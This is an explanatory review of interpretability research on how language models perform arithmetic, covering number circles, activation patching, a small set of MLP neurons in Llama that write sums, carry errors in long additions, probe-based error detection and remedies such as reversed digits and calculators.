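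The researchers looked for where the calculation happens using a trained search like the one Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. They searched the activation at the last token of the prompt for a small set of directions that holds one item, such as the starting month. Copying this part of the activation from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. They ran the search after every attention layer and every MLP, with at most 16 of the 4,096 dimensions.

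The turning point was the MLP in layer 18. This table gives the share of test pairs in which copying produced the predicted answer:

| Task | Start, before the MLP | Number added, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

When the researchers swapped the starting month after this MLP, their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points. The MLP therefore seems to replace the two inputs with the result. In plain sums, the two numbers were already harder to separate before the MLP, so the model may combine them in a slightly different way.

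Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circles that Engels and colleagues had reported. They found circles in nearly every layer at the token for the starting day or month. The circle for the answer appeared reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined its inputs. However, they searched only the five directions along which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

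### Swapping sums and months

Stronger evidence comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Patching worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question, and for months it worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly unaided.

They also copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Llama then answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases. It never became more likely to name a month. The extra hundred may arise because sums of months are always small, so the model doesn't have to represent the hundreds digit.

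This test separates the two accounts because the sums 9 and 21 both lead to September, and a model that rotates around a twelve-month circle would put them at the same point. In Llama, they produced different numbers when copied into a plain sum, so the model still represents the two sums differently at layer 18.

The patches also help locate the errors. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers copied its result into a plain sum, the correct total of 30 often appeared. Across all the month questions the model answered incorrectly, the correct total appeared in 63% of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

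The results for weekdays are less clear, because people don't agree on which day is number one. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and 0 and 10 share a point on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which were the only circles the second experiment changed. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

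### Steering with decimal circles

If the model turns months into ordinary numbers, the circles for ordinary numbers should appear in month questions too. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the result. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers also applied the probes to months, weekdays and hours and found the same circles.

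The researchers then used these probes to change the model's answers. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, which corresponds to July. They moved the activation to the position of 6 on each circle, which should make the model answer June instead. Averaged over all prompts, the probability moved to the intended month, weekday, hour or number.

To get this effect, they had to make the circles ten times as large as they are in the model's own activations. Levy and Geva needed an even larger factor to change digits in Llama 3 8B. At such strengths, an activation may have effects it never has in ordinary use. The results also varied between prompts, and steering "three months after January" mostly failed. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these circles can't fully override the rest of the calculation. The experiment shows that steering with probes trained only on sums can influence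 answers about months, but it doesn't show that the circles alone determine them.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers next looked for the neurons that write the result, choosing those in the layer 18 MLP whose output lies largely within the directions that hold the result of a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. These 28 included all the neurons found in the same way for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours.

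They then set neurons in this MLP to zero and measured how often the model was right:

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Without all the others | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution, but the model stays well above chance without them, so other layers or neurons must help. Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, though Llama handled some of these poorly even with the neurons. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right 19% of the time with them and 13% without.

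Each neuron responds at regular intervals as the sum grows, and it writes to the circle with the same period. Together, the neurons for one circle push the activation towards the right angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the circles should show:

| Period | 18 | 4 | 18 + 4 | Sums with this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
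| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° − 360° = 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° − 360° = 36° | 2, 22, 42, … |

Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' actual outputs for this prompt, which added up to roughly the right angle on all four circles. But these circles can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Circles with periods of 50 and 100 could, but the neurons for those periods were almost inactive on this prompt, so the model must get the rough size of the sum from somewhere else. Without the rest of the MLP, the model failed mostly on sums of two large numbers, which is why the researchers think their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

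The short periods help the model distinguish the correct answer from its neighbours. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two moved probability from the correct answer to the ones next to it, such as from June to May and July.

Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two signals, which suggests how the model gets from two separate numbers to a remainder of their sum. In one neuron, the first signal responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the second to added hours that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5. When both signals respond, their product is large and the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one signal for each input. In plain sums, both signals of every neuron respond to both numbers.

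A neuron like this looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' narrow rules, and the combined output of the whole group is a point on a circle, as the helix account predicts.

The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test "four months before July" or the number of months from July to September. They also didn't trace how the model converts 14 into February, where many of its errors seem to arise. The computation that Engels and colleagues studied in Mistral might still involve rotation, since nobody has repeated the tests on that model.

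### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A circle drawn through the seven days of the week also includes the points between them, and those between Monday and Tuesday might represent times such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this reading, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

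They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by at most a little over a minute. An equally large shift along a direction outside the circle, calculated from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

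The activations also stayed out of the gaps between the days when a sentence was uncertain about the day. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved inwards along it as the sentence became less certain. In web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

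Moving the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2 changed the model's output little near each weekday and quickly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An earlier study also found smooth changes when steering at a similarly late layer, but these are probably better evidence of how late activations turn into logits than of how the model represents the days.

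These results don't rule out rotation, since a model could rotate in steps of whole days. But they also fit the simpler reading that the circle holds seven labels in a sensible order. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so the same may not be true of continuous quantities. They also say they can't be certain that the model normally uses the regions where small changes have little effect.

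### Four claims in one probe result

The weekday circle shows that a shape can exist in a model's activations, and even affect its answer, without the model using it to calculate. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) separate four claims that a good probe score can seem to support. They test each claim on sums and products of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B.

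In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. If a probe appears to find a circle for the answer's last digit, it may instead be detecting a representation of 21.

The researchers listed 108 such quantities, including digits, carries and partial products, and examined the activations at the final equals sign in five layers. They call each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations a cell. The four tests don't all cover the same cells:

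| Claim | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Average activations for different values differ more than they do after shuffling the values | 89% of 1,620 cells |
| Shape | A named shape fits better than a smooth curve without repeats | A ribbon fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cells, a torus in 230 |
| Ownership | The shape stands out more after the removal of related quantities | 19% of 1,330 cells |
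| Causal use | Removing the shape's directions changes the right answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than removing random ones | 41% of owned shapes, 42% of the others |

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. The helix in this comparison had only one circle, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's had four, so the comparison doesn't show that a ribbon is better than their helix.

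For the ownership test, Kumar and colleagues listed in advance the quantities that could produce the same geometry. They removed the directions for those quantities and fitted the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grew, they called it "owned", and otherwise "inherited". None of the 217 shapes for the answer's digits and the carries counted as owned.

For some quantities, this result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the last digits, so removing the directions for the product of the last digits also removes those for the last digit of the product. The study's classification of 81% of shapes as inherited therefore doesn't mean that 81% were false discoveries. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as owned ones, so they aren't useless to the model either.

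Only 46 of the 1,330 cells (3.5%) passed all four tests. One was the sum of the two tens digits (for 54 + 38, 5 + 3 = 8) in layer 20 of GPT-J. Its ribbon stood out more after the researchers removed the directions for the two digits. Removing the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues call the count of 46 conservative because a cell has to clear a threshold in every test. A clear shape with a strong effect fails if its advantage shrinks even slightly in the ownership test, and one that passes every other test fails if its effect is 0.4 logits instead of 0.5. Removing related quantities can also delete directions that belong to the quantity under study. The count may also include false positives, because a shape can appear to belong to the quantity under study if the list of related quantities leaves out the one that produces it.

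The study also looked only at the final equals sign, so it didn't examine the shapes at the tokens for the two numbers, where Kantamneni and Tegmark first fitted their helix. The 3.5% applies only to the quantities and thresholds the study tested, and isn't a general estimate of the share of number circles that models use.

### When a patch creates its own effect

Even a successful patch can be misleading. Suppose activations had just two entries. The first holds the sum, but later layers use only the second, which is 0 on every ordinary prompt. A prompt with the sum 6 then gives (6, 0), and one with the sum 14 gives (14, 0). Copying either entry from one prompt to the other leaves the answer unchanged.

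If we copy only the part that lies along the diagonal between the two entries, the difference of 8 is split equally between them, and (6, 0) becomes (10, 4). The answer changes because the second entry is no longer 0. The patch has switched on a dormant pathway, which makes it look as if the model reads the sum from the diagonal.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this problem, now known as the subspace illusion, in 2024. It is a particular concern for trained searches, which select whatever directions change the answer as intended. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their control, which compares each shape with random directions, doesn't rule it out. A random direction is unlikely to activate the dormant pathway. Ablation doesn't solve the problem either. If the average activation is (10, 0), replacing the diagonal part of (6, 0) with its average gives (8, 2), which also switches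 on the second entry.

The objection applies to only some patches on a few directions. If the second entry also rose and fell with the sum on ordinary prompts, the pathway would be part of the model's normal calculation. Researchers therefore need to show that the part later layers use varies even without patching.

By this standard, the subspace search in *Arithmetic in the Wild* is weak evidence on its own, because it optimised the directions for their effect on the answer. The patches between sums and months are stronger evidence, since the researchers never trained the search to turn a month question into a number. The neurons are the best evidence against the objection. They are active on ordinary prompts, in a pattern that follows the sum, and setting them to zero removes something the model was already computing without adding anything along a direction the researchers chose.

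The steering experiment is more open to this objection because it made the circles ten times as large, which could activate pathways that are normally inactive. However, its probes were trained only to read sums, not selected for their effect on months. Engels and colleagues confined their circle to the five directions along which the activations vary most, so it is less likely to include a dormant direction.

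### What a claim about number geometry needs

Stronger claims need more evidence. We can claim that a model's activations contain a number if a probe recovers values left out of its training and fails on shuffled ones. *Convergent Evolution* proved that a peak in a Fourier spectrum doesn't establish even this.

To claim that the number lies on a circle or a helix, researchers also have to compare that shape with simpler ones and check whether a related quantity could produce it. In several models, helices have fit numbers better than simpler shapes. Researchers have rarely checked for related quantities. That check matters most for digits, carries and sums, because they are all functions of one another.

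Showing that the model uses the shape requires an intervention, preferably one that keeps activations within their normal range. A probe is not enough because it can also detect information that the model largely does not need, such as the start years in GPT-2.

The strongest claim is that a model calculates by moving around the circle, and testing it requires an experiment in which rival algorithms would give different results. Changing August to September on the month circle should change the answer whether the model rotates or adds 6 to 8, so it can't distinguish the two. Copying the result into a plain sum can, because 9 and 21 share a position on a 12-month circle and remain distinct only if the model adds ordinary numbers.

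## Why do carries, long numbers and multi-number sums cause errors?

Most of the sums described so far had answers that fit into one token. When an answer takes several tokens, the model writes the leftmost digits first, even though they can depend on carries from digits further right.

### When the first digit depends on the last

Quirke and Barez's one-layer network got sums like 445 + 555 = 1000 wrong. In this sum, a carry from the units passes through every column, but a model that writes one digit at a time has to write the leading 1 first. If the second number were 554, nothing would carry and the answer would be 999, so changing the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer.

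Chains like this are rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. The other 10 pairs add up to 9, and whether they produce a carry depends on the columns further right. With random digits, two neighboring columns both add up to 9 only 1% of the time, so a model can get most sums right without following carries very far.

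### Looking one digit ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models predict whether a digit will receive a carry by checking only the column to its right. This works for 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13 and the hundreds receive a carry whatever the units are. But in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that doesn't check them has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

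Adding more numbers makes more columns ambiguous. When a model adds four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. The same uncertainty arises whenever a column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9 before the incoming carry is added.

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. They calculated that a one-digit lookahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time for two numbers and 87.8% for four. For two numbers, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With a worked example in the prompt, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%. With more numbers, the two models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, though for eight or more it fell somewhat further than predicted.

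The close match for two numbers is partly a coincidence. The calculation treats all column sums from 0 to 18 as equally likely, which gives a sum of 9 about 5% of the time, but two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases. With this corrected, a model using the lookahead would score 95% on two numbers and 85% on four. Both models beat 95% when given a worked example, so they must be doing better than guessing on some of the ambiguous cases.

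Sums designed to separate the cases give better evidence. Gemma and Mistral had trouble with the first digit of the answer when the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155) and without one (256 + 142). They did well when the tens produced a carry without one from the units (252 + 163). Probe results were consistent with this. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, probes for the units digit of the answer stayed below 24% accuracy in every layer, while probes for the tens digit were notably more accurate.

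Llama 3 writes three digits as one token, and probes could read all three, but it has the same problem with carries between tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the last digit of the first token, 3, depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column. Llama's accuracy on this digit dropped sharply in such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds column, next to it. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

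### Separate neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of MLP neurons that each handle one column of digits. A neuron in the units group should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, because all three have 7 + 1 in the units column. They mainly studied models that write a three-digit answer as one token.

To test a group, they copied its activations from one sum into another. If the units group controls only the units, copying it from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. This table shows how often the model switched to exactly the intended answer in additions:

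| Model | Units group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The separation is only partial. When the researchers swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the original answer's probability fell by 79 percentage points, but the intended answer's rose by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer with both the tens and the units swapped, and about 30 went to numbers that weren't a mix of the two answers. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them. By comparison, Nikankin and colleagues preserved most of the same model's arithmetic with about 1.5% of the neurons.

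The two accounts may still describe some of the same neurons. In a small sample, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group.

Carries seem to depend on something other than the units group. When the researchers copied that group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which includes the carry. But they had selected the groups using only sums without carries. A neuron that signals a carry would not have stood out in those sums, so the groups were unlikely to include it.

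Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, showed a different pattern just before it wrote the hundreds digit. The hundreds group made up 70 to 90% of the neurons per layer from layer 28 to the end. The tens group was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank, and there was no units group. This fits a one-digit lookahead, in which the model computes the next digit, checks the neighbouring column for a carry and computes the remaining digits in later passes.

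### Carries close to a threshold

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a more gradual account of carry errors. They gave Qwen3-4B, which also uses single-digit tokens, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its final-layer activations at each digit of the answer, mainly the fifth.

The activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next. Within each cluster, they are sorted by the incoming carry, which is 0, 1 or 2. A 3 from a column sum of 3 is therefore in a different position from a 3 made from 2 plus a carry of 1. When the model writes a wrong digit, the activation usually lies in the sparse region between two clusters, and the digit is usually off by one.

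To explain this, Wen and colleagues define a column's carry potential, which is the sum of everything to its right divided by the column's place value. For the hundreds in 123 + 392 + 136, the rest is 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the potential is 1.51. The carry is the whole part, 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with a random error and then rounds down:

chance of a wrong carry = Q(d ÷ σ) + Q((1 − d) ÷ σ)

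Here d is the part of the potential after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the error (its standard deviation), and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed error exceeds z standard deviations. For sums of three numbers, the best fit was σ = 0.05. At this noise level, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, while 1.95 leads to one 16% of the time and 1.99 leads to one 42% of the time. The hundreds column has a potential of exactly 1.00 in 445 + 555 and 0.99 in 445 + 554, so the model could hardly distinguish the two.

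The measured error rates were higher when the potential was near a whole number, and the formula explained 80% of their variation. The noise grew to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. With noise of 0.25, the error rate is about 5% even at a potential of 1.5, which is as far from a threshold as possible.

A model that looked only one digit ahead would also make errors near whole numbers, but its error rate wouldn't rise gradually. If the next column adds up to 9, the model would be equally likely to be wrong at potentials of 0.91 and 0.99, because it ignores the digits further right. If noise in the potential caused the errors instead, a noise level of 0.05 would give error rates of about 4% at 0.91 and 42% at 0.99. Wen and colleagues didn't compare the two predictions directly.

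They also pushed activations from one cluster towards the next and found that those near the border between clusters switched digits after a smaller push. This is weak evidence about how the model computes carries, because this close to the output, a push towards another digit's cluster should raise that digit's logit whatever method the model uses.

Another test shows more clearly that carries are the main source of error. The researchers calculated each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, and got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

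### Detecting and correcting wrong answers

If the right digit can be read from the activations even when the model writes a wrong one, a probe could catch the error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. In late layers, one probe could read the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another could read the correct digit, both with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the model's digit would be right were also over 90% accurate on a test set where half the answers were wrong.

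At layer 5, probes could already read most digits of the two numbers but couldn't yet read the answer, which suggests that the probes weren't simply doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the later activations contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to refine.

Without further training, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on addition steps within written solutions to word problems. Correcting the errors was much harder. The best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. For each flagged step, the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. The most successful wording fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged.

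Wen and colleagues found that prompting Qwen3-4B to try again fixed only 0.08% of its errors. Overwriting digits that didn't fit the column sum and carry predicted by probes raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Replacing digits with the output of a probe trained on the right answers raised it to 89.1%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on their theory of carries.

Detection would also be less useful for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of sums wrong, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 9 of the 10 wrong ones, but it would also flag 99 right ones.

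### Why longer numbers go wrong

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, studied errors in the leading models of 2025. They asked the models to add two random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every model they tested, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

Two types of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits with different place values. For 555555 + 123456, it might shift the second number by one place and begin its answer with 179011. In a close-carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Most of Claude's errors involved close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers.

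The way numbers are split into tokens explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which meant every token had three digits. However, models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help, perhaps because there are fewer of them to line up.

Longer sums contain more close carries, so a model is more likely to get at least one wrong, even if each is easy. About 20% of columns are close carries, meaning they add up to 9 or 10 once the incoming carry is included. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that chance is 86% for a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries, but 13% for a 1,000-digit sum with 200. Bie and colleagues found that errors often followed this pattern, most closely in Gemma 3 27B.

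A long chain of carries isn't necessarily harder than a short one. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model scored 96.8 to 100% on problems with long chains, higher than on any other group. These problems were specially constructed, and some were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains.

### What each remedy fixes

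Writing the answer in reverse removes the need to look ahead. For 445 + 555, the model would write 0, 0, 0 and then 1. At each step, it can work out the incoming carry from the column it has just finished. If it wrote 0 for 4 + 5, that column must have received a carry and passed one on. The small transformers in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, which learned addition with reversed digits, therefore didn't have to work out later digits in advance. Reversal alone wasn't enough for the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, because each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits.

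Writing out the steps spreads the calculation over many passes and records carries and intermediate results as text. A model can add four numbers two at a time, for example 186 + 261 = 447, 447 + 198 = 645, then 645 + 256 = 901. This keeps the carry into each column to at most 1, so fewer columns are ambiguous. But the model can still make mistakes in the steps, and long calculations use many tokens. In *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of 220 long problems without written steps and only 3 with them.

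Position-aware embeddings address misalignment. Abacus embeddings, for example, label each digit with its place within its number, which helps the model match digits in the same column, but the model still has to learn how to carry. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), GPT-2 small learned addition from numbers with up to six digits. A column-based format raised its accuracy from 30% to 99.5% at those lengths and from 0% to 58% at seven and eight digits, but accuracy reached only 1.4% at nine and ten digits.

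An experiment with hand-built weights separates the two problems even more clearly. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes how an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. Some components measure the length of the numbers, and others use that length to fetch the matching digits for each column. The modified models made no mistakes on test sums of up to 30 digits, although the agent could only test sums of up to 12 digits. But a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error. Five given columns of random digits all add up to 9 only once in 100,000 cases, so random tests can easily miss the flaw.

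A calculator removes both problems because ordinary software aligns the digits and handles the carries. The model still has to call the calculator and copy the result, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made its few remaining errors in these two steps.

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad is a compromise between written steps and a calculator. He trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to work on a sheet while seeing only three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The model supplies every digit of the result, while ordinary software lays out the problem, moves the view and writes the digits down. Only 2,446 views can occur, and the model handles all of them correctly, so the results are exact at any length if the software is also correct. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can guarantee exact results at any length if the model can also read its earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning.

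### How well current models do

Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad with ten language models in October 2026. The 220 problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and each model could write up to 32,768 tokens:

| Model | Correct out of 220 |
|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
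| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without written steps | 23 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude and Gemini got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Of these 40 sums, which had 26,000 columns in total, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 37, Claude 36 and Gemini 27. The one-digit lookahead of the 7-billion-parameter models clearly doesn't limit the strongest models when they have room to write out their work. The five open-weight models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on long problems.

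The remaining errors are hard to notice because GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as its correct ones. A calculator is therefore still safer for very long sums.

These scores don't measure how well the same models calculate without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a mental-arithmetic test that requires frontier models to answer directly, but its problems combine only two to five whole numbers, about 99% of them below 10. It therefore can't measure how far ahead these models can follow a carry in a single pass.
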